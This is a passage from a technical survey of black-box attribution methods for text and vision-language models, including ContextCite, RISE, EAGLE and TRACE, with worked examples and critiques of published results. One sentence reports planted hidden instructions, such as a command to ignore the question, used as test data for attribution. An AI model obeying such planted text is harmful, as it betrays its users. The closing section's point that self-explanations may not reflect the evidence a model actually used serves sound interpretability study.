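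Sampling doesn't always save many tokens. Patel and colleagues used several methods to divide credit among documents for questions in the MuSiQue dataset, which require combining facts from more than one document. Their own method, MaxShapley, used 5.4% as many tokens as the exact calculation. Kernel SHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement with human annotations, or about 80% as many as the exact calculation.

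MaxShapley needs little compute because it never runs the original model with documents missing. A judge model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. MaxShapley then computes the Shapley values from these scores with simple arithmetic. This may be a fair way to pay publishers, which is the use Patel and colleagues intend, but it measures how well a document supports the answer, not whether the model used it.

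### Which image region works with which word

A list of scores for regions and words doesn't show which of them work together. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, calculate an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a word. For patch $i$, word $j$ and a set $S$ of other parts, they define

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

This is the interaction between the image and the text again, but for one patch and one word, with some of the other parts visible. Averaging it over many sets $S$ gives the entry $\Phi_{ij}$. The result is a table with a row for every patch and a column for every word. (The published formula includes a factor of ½ that the sampling estimate lacks, so the estimates are twice as large as the formula implies. The signs are the same.)

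A positive entry means that the patch and the word together add more than the sum of what each adds without the other. For example, a patch showing a brown dog may contribute little to the answer unless the question contains the word "white".

A negative entry means that the two parts add less together than separately. Wang and Wang acknowledge that this can indicate either redundancy or conflict. Suppose the score is 0 without either part and 1 with just one of them. If it stays at 1 with both, they provide the same evidence and the entry is −1. If it falls to 0 with both, they conflict and the entry is −2. The negative entry doesn't mean that the patch counts against the answer in either case.

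One of their examples is a photo of a brown dog and a white dog with the question "Are both dogs white?" The model correctly answered "No". The patches showing the brown dog had strong positive entries, and those showing the white dog had negative ones. Wang and Wang conclude that the negative interactions filtered out evidence that might have supported "Yes". They may be right, but the entries alone don't show this, because the white dog's patches could also have been redundant.

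When the model's answer is wrong, it also matters which answer the investigator scores. Wang and Wang say they use the logit of the predicted answer, the raw score from which the model calculates that answer's probability, but they define the symbol in their formula as the correct answer. In one case, a model diagnosed Robinow syndrome in a patient who had Cornelia de Lange syndrome, and the entries around the eyes and mouth were mostly negative. If the score was for the correct diagnosis, the model may have discounted important evidence, as Wang and Wang suggest. If it was for the wrong diagnosis, the entries mean these areas and the question gave less joint support to the mistake.

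Positive interactions made up 54% of the total interaction in the table for a correct diagnosis and 46% in the table for the wrong one. Random errors around zero would give about 50%, so these shares are weak evidence that the model combined the inputs differently in the two cases.

The number of model runs grows with the product of the numbers of sampled sets, patches and words. Wang and Wang use 128 sets and 49 patches, so a six-word question requires on the order of 38,000 runs. At one second per run, that would take more than ten hours. Their tests took about 70 seconds per example on a laptop, using ViLT, GestaltMML and CLIP, which are small models that return a score for an answer or for the match between an image and a caption. Wang and Wang describe MultiSHAP as suitable for closed models but haven't tested it on generated text.

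### RISE: averaging over random masks

Scoring every pair is unnecessary if the investigator only wants a map of the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover the image with random masks and record the score for each. To make a mask, they switch the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, enlarge the grid with smooth transitions and shift it by a random amount. This avoids sharp edges and doesn't require an object detector. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is

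$$R(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{k=1}^{N} v(M_k)\, M_k(\lambda),$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $M_k(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it (with values in between at the smooth transitions), $v(M_k)$ is the model's score for the masked image, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on image classifiers. In one photo of sheep, a classifier also detected a cow, and RISE traced the detection to a black sheep.

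Apart from the smooth transitions, RISE estimates the average score over all masks that leave the pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows. This average isn't zero for an irrelevant pixel. Suppose the photo of the couple also contains a clock that never affects the answer. If each object is visible half the time, the measures are:

| Measure | Man | Woman | Cup | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
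| Average score when visible (RISE) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Average when visible minus average when hidden | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the clock mattered almost as much as the man. Subtracting the average score when the object is hidden avoids this mistake and takes no extra runs. The differences sum to 0.55 instead of 0.6 because they give every set of the other objects the same weight, whereas Shapley values give every set size the same total weight.

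The formula has another weakness when there are few masks, because it divides by the expected number of masks in which a pixel is visible, not the actual number. Suppose the model's score is 0.9 for every mask, and each pixel has a 50% chance of being visible. With 100 masks, a pixel that is visible 55 times scores 0.99 and one that is visible 45 times scores 0.81. The map would show a pattern even though no pixel affects the score. Dividing by the actual count gives both pixels 0.9.

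RISE doesn't assume that effects add up or that most pixels are irrelevant, but it needs many runs to measure small effects. In the example, it would take about 310 random masks for the cup's difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. Running all the combinations of the man, the woman and the cup takes eight runs, so random masks make sense only when there are too many parts to run every combination.

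### ContextCite: fitting a sparse linear model

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs fewer runs because it assumes more. It is based on LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016 and which fits a simple model to the outputs for random variations of one input. ContextCite works as follows:

1. The investigator divides the context into sentences and removes a random selection, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
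2. The model re-scores the original answer, or one statement in it, and the investigator converts the probability to log-odds.
3. After repeating this 32 times or more, the investigator fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

The fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Bigl(g_k - b - \sum_j w_j z_{kj}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

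where $g_k$ is the log-odds in run $k$, $z_{kj}$ is 1 if that run includes sentence $j$ and 0 if not, $w_j$ is the weight of the sentence, and $b$ is a constant. The last term, known as the LASSO penalty, sets small weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer sentences with any credit.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Since 32 equations can't determine 98 weights on their own, the fit needs the penalty, and it can succeed if only a few sentences matter. They checked this assumption on news summaries and questions about text, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two. Usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts.

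The linear model also assumes that effects add up in log-odds. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) found broader support for this assumption. On questions about several documents, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time.

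The correlation of 0.97 supports testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, as Liu and colleagues do. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, leave-one-out takes 101 runs. Testing the paragraphs, keeping the top two and then testing their 20 sentences takes about 32. However, exceptions are still possible, such as a paragraph that states the same fact twice.

ContextCite handles some redundancy better than leave-one-out. Suppose two passages contain the same fact, and the log-odds are 2 if at least one passage is present and −2 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero. In ContextCite's random runs, both are missing a quarter of the time, so before the penalty each gets a weight of about 2, and the weights add up to the drop of 4 caused by removing both.

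This fails when more passages contain the fact. If there are five, all five are missing in only one run out of 32 on average, and there is about a 36% chance that 32 runs include no such case. The log-odds would then be 2 every time, and the fit would show no effect for any of the passages. Removing all the similar passages together would reveal the error.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out and the other methods they compared. They also planted hidden instructions that changed the model's response, such as a command to ignore the question, in the context. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that it can find a single dominant cause, although that is the easiest case for a sparse model.

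The number of runs for 15 parts, including the run with all parts present, shows what each approach costs:

| Approach | Runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 16 |
| Each part removed, and each part alone | 32 |
| ContextCite with 32 random sets | 33 |
| 100 random orders | up to 1,402 |
| Every combination | 32,768 |

These numbers are for scored access. With text-only access, repeating each run 20 times would turn 33 runs into 660.

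### Images and passages in one fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed ContextCite for text. *MULTATTNATTRIB* notes that existing methods of this kind leave out images. Its own method scores images and passages together, but it uses the model's attention, so it doesn't work on a black box.

Yan and colleagues ran ContextCite on a mix of images and text to compare it with their own attention-based method. They used 400 questions about long documents, each with 15 excerpts, about ten text passages and five images. They replaced hidden passages with blank tokens and hidden images with black ones, which kept the input length the same. They never hid the question, and it could not receive credit.

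To compare the methods, they hid the excerpts that each one ranked highest and measured how much more the answer's average log-probability per token fell than when they hid the same number of random excerpts. They hid two excerpts for the whole answer and one for a single sentence. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

| Method | Extra runs | Whole answer | Single sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
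| ContextCite | 33 | 0.389 | 0.397 |
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 0.368 | 0.404 |
| Similarity between sentence and excerpt | 0 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

ContextCite and leave-one-out did about equally well, and both clearly beat a method that only looked for similar content. But with 15 parts, ContextCite took twice as many runs as leave-one-out. It saves runs only when there are many more parts than random sets. Yan and colleagues point out that both methods had an advantage because they used the same placeholders and score as the test.

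This experiment treated each image as a single part, so the results show which image mattered but not which region. Nobody appears to have published a test of a sparse fit that combines image regions with passages. Such a fit would raise three problems.

The penalty could remove the image's effect altogether. Suppose the film adds 3 to the log-odds, spread evenly over 60 patches, and the note adds 2, spread evenly over 7 words. Each patch has an effect of 0.05 and each word about 0.29. If the penalty removes everything below 0.1, every patch gets zero and the film appears to have no effect, although it mattered more than the note. Dividing the film into a few large regions reduces this problem. The investigator can also penalise each input as a group, so that the fit keeps or drops the film as a whole.

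If random selection hides each of 15 regions half the time, it hides the entire film in only one run out of 32,768 on average. When any single region is enough for the answer, the fit has a worse version of the problem it has with five passages that repeat a fact. The investigator should deliberately include runs with no film and runs with no note.

A linear model also has no term for the interaction between the image and the text, which made up 28% to 39% of the credit in the dermatology cases of Hasić and colleagues. Adding a term for every pair of a region and a passage would capture some of this interaction, but 15 regions and 10 passages would need 150 extra terms and many more runs. One can check for the interaction with fewer runs by leaving some of them out of the fit and predicting their scores. If the predictions are much worse for runs in which parts of both inputs are missing,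 the separate scores for regions and passages omit an important interaction.

### A trained surrogate for text-only access

ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which many closed models don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes ESCI, which needs only prompts and the text of the responses. The paper tests ESCI on text prompts, not images.

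ESCI trains two small models. The first is an energy-based model, which gives a prompt and a response a number that is low if they fit together and high if they don't. It learns from thousands of real prompts and responses of the model under study, contrasted with mismatched pairs and responses by people or other models. The second model, the interpreter, learns to select the sentences of a prompt that explain a given sentence of the response. Training rewards it if the selected sentences fit the response well, the remaining sentences fit it badly, and the selection is small. After training, the interpreter can analyse a new prompt and response without querying the original model.

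Rezaee and colleagues used 20,000 queries to train ESCI. They compare this with a text-only version of LIME, which used 1,000 queries per prompt, and calculate that ESCI takes fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. But their prompts averaged only about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out would take 16 queries per prompt. Compared with leave-one-out, ESCI takes fewer queries only after 1,250 prompts, or after about 63 if the investigator runs each leave-one-out query 20 times. The investigator would also have to retrain ESCI for another model, and possibly after an update to the same one.

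To test whether the selected sentences mattered, they ran the original model once with only those sentences and once without them. The difference in how well the chosen response sentence survived should be large and positive. They measured survival by whether the new response entails the sentence, by embedding similarity, and by the sentence's log-likelihood. These are the differences for Llama-3.1-8B on biographies written from lists of facts:

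| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text-only version | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in the prompt and the response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI was much better than random selection, but LIME beat it on all three measures and simple word matching beat it on two. Rezaee and colleagues prefer entailment because the other measures favour methods that pick sentences with the same wording as the response. This is a reasonable argument for a task that mostly involves rephrasing facts, but LIME was ahead on entailment too, so ESCI's advantage is that it needs less computation per prompt.

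ESCI also learns mainly which sentences tend to go together, which is weaker evidence than a change in the output after removing part of the input. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational rather than causal. They include an optional training step that queries the original model with shortened prompts, but found it unnecessary on their standard benchmarks.

This would be a serious limitation in the X-ray example. Both the note and the answer mention an enlarged heart, so a surrogate trained on matching content would probably attribute the answer to the note, even if the model had used only the film. Extending the surrogate to images would require a way to represent regions of the film, as well as thousands of films paired with the model's answers. The surrogate would also have to learn from films with regions removed, because the film and the note usually agree.

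## Searching for the smallest set of image regions that supports an answer

Even with a score for every region of an X-ray, a doctor must still decide how many regions count as evidence. If the heart scores 0.30, the right lung 0.12 and 60 other regions between 0.01 and 0.03, there is no obvious cutoff. Another approach is to search for a small set of regions that is both sufficient and necessary. A set is sufficient if the model still gives its answer when only those regions are visible, and necessary if the model stops giving that answer when the investigator hides only those regions.

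These two conditions can lead to different sets. In the photo of the couple having coffee, the smallest sufficient set for the answer that someone is at the table contains one person, but the investigator has to hide both people to change the answer. For the word "couple", the smallest sufficient set contains both people, but hiding one is enough to change the answer. A search for a single set that meets both conditions is therefore a compromise.

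Trying every set is impossible, since 64 regions form about 150 billion different sets of 10. Practical methods add one region at a time.

### How EAGLE builds the set

EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, works as follows:

1. A superpixel algorithm called SLICO divides the image into about 64 regions of similar colour.
2. The investigator chooses which tokens of the answer to explain and holds the original answer fixed.
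3. For each candidate region, EAGLE measures how probable those tokens are when the model sees only the regions chosen so far plus the candidate, and how probable they are when it sees only the rest of the image.
4. EAGLE adds the candidate with the best combined score, then repeats step 3 until every region has a place in the order.
5. It converts the order into a saliency map, which colours each region by importance.

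This is a greedy search, because it takes the best option at each step and never reverses a choice. The combined score of a set $S$ is

$$F(S) = \sum_{t \in T} p_t(S) + \sum_{t \in T} \bigl(1 - p_t(V \setminus S)\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the set of all regions, $T$ contains the positions of the chosen tokens, and $p_t(S)$ is the probability of the original token at position $t$ when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The first sum measures sufficiency (Chen and colleagues call it the "insight score") and the second measures necessity. The prompt and the earlier words of the answer stay in place throughout, so those words can hide the image's influence, as in the example of "bananas". The method also needs a service that returns the probabilities of words the investigator supplies.

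Suppose a film has only four regions and the investigator wants to explain the single token "yes". Its probability is 0.95 with the whole film visible and 0.30 with all of it hidden. With invented values, the first step looks like this:

| Candidate | $p$ when only this is visible | $p$ when only this is hidden | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 |
| Right lung | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 |
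| Left lung | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 |
| Empty corner | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 |

EAGLE picks the heart. Apart from a constant, the combined score at this step is the region's effect when restored first plus its leave-one-out effect. These are the same two measurements whose average approximates a Shapley value. The second step tests each remaining region together with the heart:

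| Candidate set | $p$ when only this is visible | $p$ when only this is hidden | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and right lung | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 + 0.65 = 1.50 |
| Heart and left lung | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.80 + 0.65 = 1.45 |
| Heart and empty corner | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 |

The right lung comes second. The left lung is third and raises the score to 1.65, and the corner is last and adds nothing.

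The result is a ranking of regions, so the investigator still has to decide how many to include in the set. If the set has to restore 80% of the original probability (0.76), the heart and the right lung are enough. At 90% (0.855), the left lung is also needed. An investigator who reports "the smallest set" should therefore report the threshold too.

### A problem with the saliency map

To colour the map, EAGLE gives the first region a score of 0 and every later region

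$$A_i = A_{i-1} - \bigl|F(S_i) - F(S_{i-1})\bigr|,$$

where $S_i$ contains the first $i$ regions in the order. The four scores in the example are 0, −0.35, −0.50 and −0.50. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they are 1 for the heart, 0.30 for the right lung, and 0 for both the left lung and the corner. The left lung thus gets the same colour as the empty corner, although adding it raised the probability of "yes" from 0.85 to 0.95.

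This happens because the formula subtracts each region's gain from that region's own score. A region that adds nothing gets the same score as the one before it, while a region that adds a lot scores far lower. If the heart alone had restored everything, the later gains would all be zero and the whole map would be one colour. The order doesn't have this problem, so reporting it with the probability at each step is safer than relying on the colours.

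### What the search costs

To order 64 regions, EAGLE tries 64 candidates in the first step, 63 in the second and so on. This takes 2,080 evaluations by Chen and colleagues' formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}|V|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}|V|$, where $|V|$ is the number of regions. They count each evaluation as one inference, but each needs two model runs, one with the candidate set visible and one with it hidden, so the total is about 4,160 runs. Gu and colleagues' greedy searches took a similar number, averaging 4,092 to 4,255 runs per question on two vision-language models.

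EAGLE took 436 seconds to explain a word in a caption on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, took 25 and 53 seconds, and TAM, which reads the model's activations, took 5. Through a hosted service at one second per run, 4,160 runs would take 69 minutes. If the service returned only text, repeating each run 20 times to estimate a probability would raise the total to 83,200 runs.

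An investigator who only wants a small set can stop the search early. Finding the first 10 of the 64 regions takes 595 evaluations, or 1,190 runs. Dividing the image into fewer regions also reduces the number of runs. With 36 regions, the full search takes 1,332. When Chen and colleagues tested this on captions, the average probability of the answer as regions were restored was only slightly lower with 36 regions (0.69) than with 64 (0.70).

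### Results on captions

That average is the insertion score, which is high if the top-ranked regions quickly restore the answer. The deletion score is the same average as the investigator removes the regions in order, and a low score is better. Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ on whole captions. The table gives the better of the two gradient methods for each measure:

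| Model | Insertion, EAGLE | Insertion, best gradient method | Deletion, EAGLE | Deletion, best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

EAGLE was ahead on every model, partly because it optimizes the measures used to test it. At each step, its combined score is the height of the insertion curve plus 1 minus the height of the deletion curve, so it searches directly for an order that does well on these two tests, while the gradient methods don't. The results are good evidence that the search finds regions with large effects when masked, but weaker evidence that the model relied on those regions in the original image.

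The Pointing Game is a more independent test because EAGLE's search doesn't favor any particular location. For object words in captions, the highest point of EAGLE's map fell inside the object's box 78% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with 67% for IGOS++ and 54% for TAM. On LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 81%, 66% and 18%. So the regions EAGLE finds are mostly sensible, although a model can also name an object because of its surroundings.

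EAGLE's lead was much smaller on MMVP, which asks about visual details such as whether a shark's belly is visible. For LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE's insertion score was 0.80 and its deletion score 0.75, so it made little difference whether the top-ranked regions were added first or removed first. Chen and colleagues explain that much of such an answer comes from reasoning and language priors. For tokens that changed clearly when the whole image was masked, the scores were 0.69 and 0.50, so an average over a whole answer can hide a strong effect on a few words.

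They also tested the two halves of the combined score separately on captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

| Score used in the search | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Each half mainly improves the measure that matches it, and using both worsens neither measure much. But the sufficiency score alone gives almost the same insertion score with half the runs, so it is a reasonable choice when the only goal is to find which regions are enough for the answer.

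### Image evidence or language prior?

EAGLE also uses the order of the regions to estimate how much each token depends on the image, because comparing the full image with no image can miss the effect. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.40 with no image, 0.90 with only the dog visible, and 0.45 with the whole photo, which also contains a toy fox. The difference between the whole photo and no image is only 0.05, even though showing just the dog raises the probability by 0.50.

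The influence score of Chen and colleagues adds up the token's height above its lowest probability:

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \Bigl(p_t(S_r) - \min_{1 \le j \le n} p_t(S_j)\Bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of regions.

However, the algorithm in their supplement adds up how far each probability lies below the *highest* value. The two versions can rank tokens in opposite ways. Suppose "dog" has probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 over four steps, and "lawn" has 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The formula above gives "dog" 2.4 and "lawn" 0.8, while the supplement's algorithm gives "dog" 0.8 and "lawn" 2.4. Both words depend on the image, but the formula gives higher scores to tokens that recover early, and the algorithm to those that recover late. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version produced them.

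Both versions give zero to a token that recovers fully with the first region. An easy fix is to add the step with no regions visible and report the difference between the highest and lowest probability. This gives at least 0.8 for both "dog" and "lawn".

A low influence score can also result from evidence in the prompt text, not just from a language prior. EAGLE searches only the image and leaves the whole prompt in place. If the prompt includes a note that mentions an enlarged heart, the probability of "yes" may stay near 0.95 however much of the film is visible. The influence score would then be close to zero, as it would be with a language prior, even though the model took the answer from the note. Running the search again without the note would show whether the film can affect the answer.

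### Where greedy search comes from, and what it guarantees

*Less is More* (2024) treated the choice of image regions as a problem of selecting the best subset and solved it greedily. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, applied this approach to models that find objects named in a text prompt. Their sufficiency score, which they call the clue score, is

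$$s_{\text{clue}}(S) = \max_i \; \text{IoU}(b_{\text{target}}, b_i) \cdot s_{c,i},$$

where $b_{\text{target}}$ is the box to explain, $b_i$ is one of the boxes the model draws when it sees only $S$, IoU measures how well the two overlap, and $s_{c,i}$ is the model's confidence that box $i$ contains the right kind of object. A second score, the collaboration score, is 1 minus the same quantity when the regions in $S$ are hidden. EAGLE keeps this structure but uses token probabilities in place of boxes and confidences.

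Visual Precision Search had an insertion score of 0.55 on everyday photos with Grounding DINO, a detector that gives confidences, compared with 0.44 for D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. Florence-2 gives no confidences, so the search used only the overlap between boxes. The search still had a slightly better insertion score than D-RISE (0.78 against 0.75), and its deletion score, where lower is better, was half as high (0.05 against 0.10). Such a search can therefore work without probabilities if the answer is a location, because overlap changes gradually, unlike a "yes" or "no".

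Both papers prove that greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size if the score meets two conditions. Adding a region must never lower the score, and the gain from adding a given region must never increase as the set grows. A score that meets the second condition, diminishing returns, is called "submodular". The proofs also assume that each added region contributes to the explanation, which the investigator can't know beforehand.

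Even a region that contributes can break the second condition. In the film example, the right lung gains 0.20 when it comes first and 0.35 after the heart, because the model can then compare the heart with the width of the chest. For vision-language models, Chen and colleagues accept that the score isn't strictly submodular. They rely on a weaker guarantee of $1 - e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest ratio, over all choices of a starting set $L$ and an added set $S$, between the sum of the separate gains and the joint gain:

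$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S} \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \bigl[F(L \cup \{i\}) - F(L)\bigr]}{F(L \cup S) - F(L)}.$$

In the example, the two lungs have the lowest ratio. Their gains are 0.15 and 0.20 separately and 0.50 together, assuming that "yes" has a probability of 0.45 with only the lungs visible. This gives a $\gamma$ of 0.70 and a guarantee of 50%. For a real image, calculating $\gamma$ exactly would require running the model on every combination of regions, so the investigator can't know how strong the guarantee is.

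The guarantee is weak in any case. Compared with choosing no regions, choosing the heart and right lung raises the score by 1.15, while choosing the heart and empty corner raises it by 0.80, or 70% as much. The second pair would meet even the stronger guarantee, although the corner contributes nothing. The guarantee also applies only to the score of a set of a given size, so it doesn't ensure that the search finds the smallest sufficient set.

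### When two regions matter only together

Suppose a model assigns "bicycle" a probability of 1 when both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise. A search that uses only the sufficiency score has no basis for choosing a wheel over a patch of sky at the first step, because each scores 0 on its own.

The necessity score solves this case because hiding either wheel lowers the probability from 1 to 0, so each wheel has a combined score of 1 and the sky has 0. The collaboration score in Visual Precision Search is also meant to find regions that contribute only in combination.

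Scoring regions by restoring or hiding them one at a time fails when a second group of regions also supports the answer. Suppose the model can recognise a bicycle from either of two pairs of parts, one of which is the handlebars and saddle. Restoring any single part doesn't help because the model needs a complete pair, and hiding any single part doesn't hurt because the other pair remains. All four parts then score 0, the same as the sky, so the search has to choose at random.

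If the search starts with the front wheel, the next step is another tie, because adding the rear wheel and adding the saddle both score 1. The rear wheel completes a pair, which makes the set sufficient. With the saddle added instead, neither pair is intact outside the set, so the set is necessary. If the search picks the saddle, it needs a third part before the visible set is sufficient, although two would have been enough.

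Greedy search can also commit too early when every part has some effect. Suppose the handlebars alone give a probability of 0.60, each wheel alone gives 0.30, the two wheels together give 0.95, and the handlebars with one wheel give 0.70. A sufficiency search with a threshold of 0.90 starts with the handlebars and then has to add both wheels. It returns three regions, although the two wheels would have been enough, and the order in which it added the regions doesn't reveal this.

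The investigator can check for unneeded regions at the end by removing each region from the chosen set in turn. Removing the handlebars leaves the probability at 0.95, so the set doesn't need them. This check takes only one run per region, but it can't find a better set made of regions the search never chose.

### Better starting points

Gu and colleagues propose two ways to find combinations of regions before the greedy search begins. One of them, CoPAIR, merges the 64 regions into about 16 larger groups, tests each group alone, and then tests pairs of the most promising groups. This would find the two wheels if each wheel fell within a single group, but a large group can also include irrelevant background.

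TRACE searches for sets of a fixed size. For questions to vision-language models, it works as follows:

1. It draws 32 random sets of 10 regions and measures how probable the target answer is with only each set visible.
2. It keeps the best seven sets and makes the regions that appear in them more likely to be drawn again.
3. After five rounds, it returns the best set it has tested.

This takes about 165 runs, because TRACE tests only sufficiency. The investigator can use the 10 regions as the result or as the start of a greedy search that orders the rest. Gu and colleagues compared these options with PhaseWin, an earlier method that speeds up greedy search by not testing every remaining region again at each step. These are the results on questions from RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photo:

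| Search | Runs, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Insertion, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Runs, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Insertion, LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4,092 | 0.8055 | 4,241 | 0.7683 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 3,878 | 0.8045 | 3,994 | 0.7859 |
| PhaseWin | 2,061 | 0.7783 | 1,708 | 0.7487 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 1,931 | 0.7810 | 1,458 | 0.7620 |

A better starting point made little difference to greedy search on Qwen and helped slightly on LLaVA. This suggests that missed combinations were not a serious problem on these questions, at least as measured by insertion score. The method in the bottom row looks like the best choice for most purposes, since it scores less than 0.03 below plain greedy search on insertion and needs less than half as many runs.

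The gains were larger for image classifiers. On 100 correctly classified images, greedy search had an insertion score of 0.839, or 0.872 when it started from the regions TRACE had chosen. Starting from random sets gave about 0.826, so the improvement came from TRACE's choice of regions.

On the same images, the regions TRACE selected also depended on how many it was set to return. When Gu and colleagues requested 10 regions instead of 8, the top 8 of the 10 shared only 46% of their regions with the original set of 8. This is well above the roughly 13% expected for two unrelated sets, but more than half of the "smallest set" still changed. The insertion scores of the two versions were almost equal (0.866 and 0.872). TRACE's random sampling may explain some of the change in regions. Another likely reason is that many different sets are about equally good. If so, a single set is one example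 of sufficient evidence, and a region outside it may matter just as much.

How the image is divided can also change the set. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* addresses a similar problem in maps computed from a model's internal states. It resizes or pads the image in several ways, which moves the borders between patches, and averages the resulting maps. On captions from Qwen2-VL 2B, the full method raised a measure of overlap with the marked objects from 39.1 to 44.5. Although the method doesn't search for a subset or work on a black box, an investigator can similarly repeat a black-box search with several divisions of the image and report the areas that appear each time.

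### Does a corrected answer show the cause?

Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to explain hallucinations. For RePOPE questions that a model had answered wrongly, they searched for the regions that would support the correct answer, then removed the regions that hindered it until the model changed its answer. On all three models tested, EAGLE corrected slightly more than twice as many answers as the next-best method while removing at most 10% of the regions.

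Gu and colleagues repeated the test and reported the correction rates. Within the 10% limit, greedy search corrected 71% of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, compared with 38% for LLaVA-CAM. With no limit, it corrected 99%, compared with 70% for LLaVA-CAM and 73% for IGOS++.

Some individual cases are convincing because the identified region suggests a specific reason for the mistake. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a photo that showed a surfboard, and EAGLE traced the mistake to the surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly covered by a fork but found the spoon once the head of the fork was hidden.

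Other corrections may have little to do with what caused the error. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL missed a truck, but answered "yes" after the researchers blacked out some regions. It described the truck as partly covered by a large black shape that seemed to have been edited into the photo. The black shape itself may have suggested a hidden object. Hiding part of a photo can also correct a wrong "yes", because less remains that could look like the object. And if the probability of the wrong answer was only 0.52, almost any change to the image might have changed the answer.

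Another concern is that EAGLE looks for regions that make the correct answer more probable, so it would tend to find a mask that changes the answer whether or not the masked region caused the mistake. The problem is greater for TRACE. Gu and colleagues found that showing the models only the 10 regions TRACE had chosen corrected 94% of Qwen's wrong answers and 96% of LLaVA's. But TRACE had tried up to 160 sets per photo, each hiding about 54 of the 64 regions, and kept the one that most favoured the correct answer. Hiding most of a photo doesn't always correct a mistake, since LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ failed on roughly 30% of the photos even when every possible cutoff was tried. Still, a high correction rate after up to 160 attempts mainly shows that some partial view of the photo leads to the right answer.

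A fair control would try the same number of random masks of the same size. If the best of 160 random masks corrects nearly as many answers as the search does, the search reveals little about the cause. The investigator can also fill the suspected region with realistic background instead of black to test whether the black shape itself changed the answer.

The most informative test uses new photos. If LLaVA reported a snowboard because it mistook the surfboard for one, it should also report snowboards in other photos of surfboards, and much less often in similar beach scenes without surfboards. Unlike the original correction, this prediction could easily turn out to be wrong.

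## Asking the model which evidence it used

Asking the model "Did your answer come from the X-ray or the note?" takes one run, while a greedy search over 64 regions takes thousands. It also needs no masks and works with text-only access. The model might reply, "Mainly the X-ray, because the heart takes up more than half the width of the chest." Researchers call such a reply a self-explanation.

The model generates this reply in the same way as any other text, even though it reads like an account of what happened. The reply could reflect the evidence behind the answer or what radiologists usually write to justify this diagnosis. In the second case, the model might write the same thing after copying its answer from the note.

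### What a faithful report would have to predict

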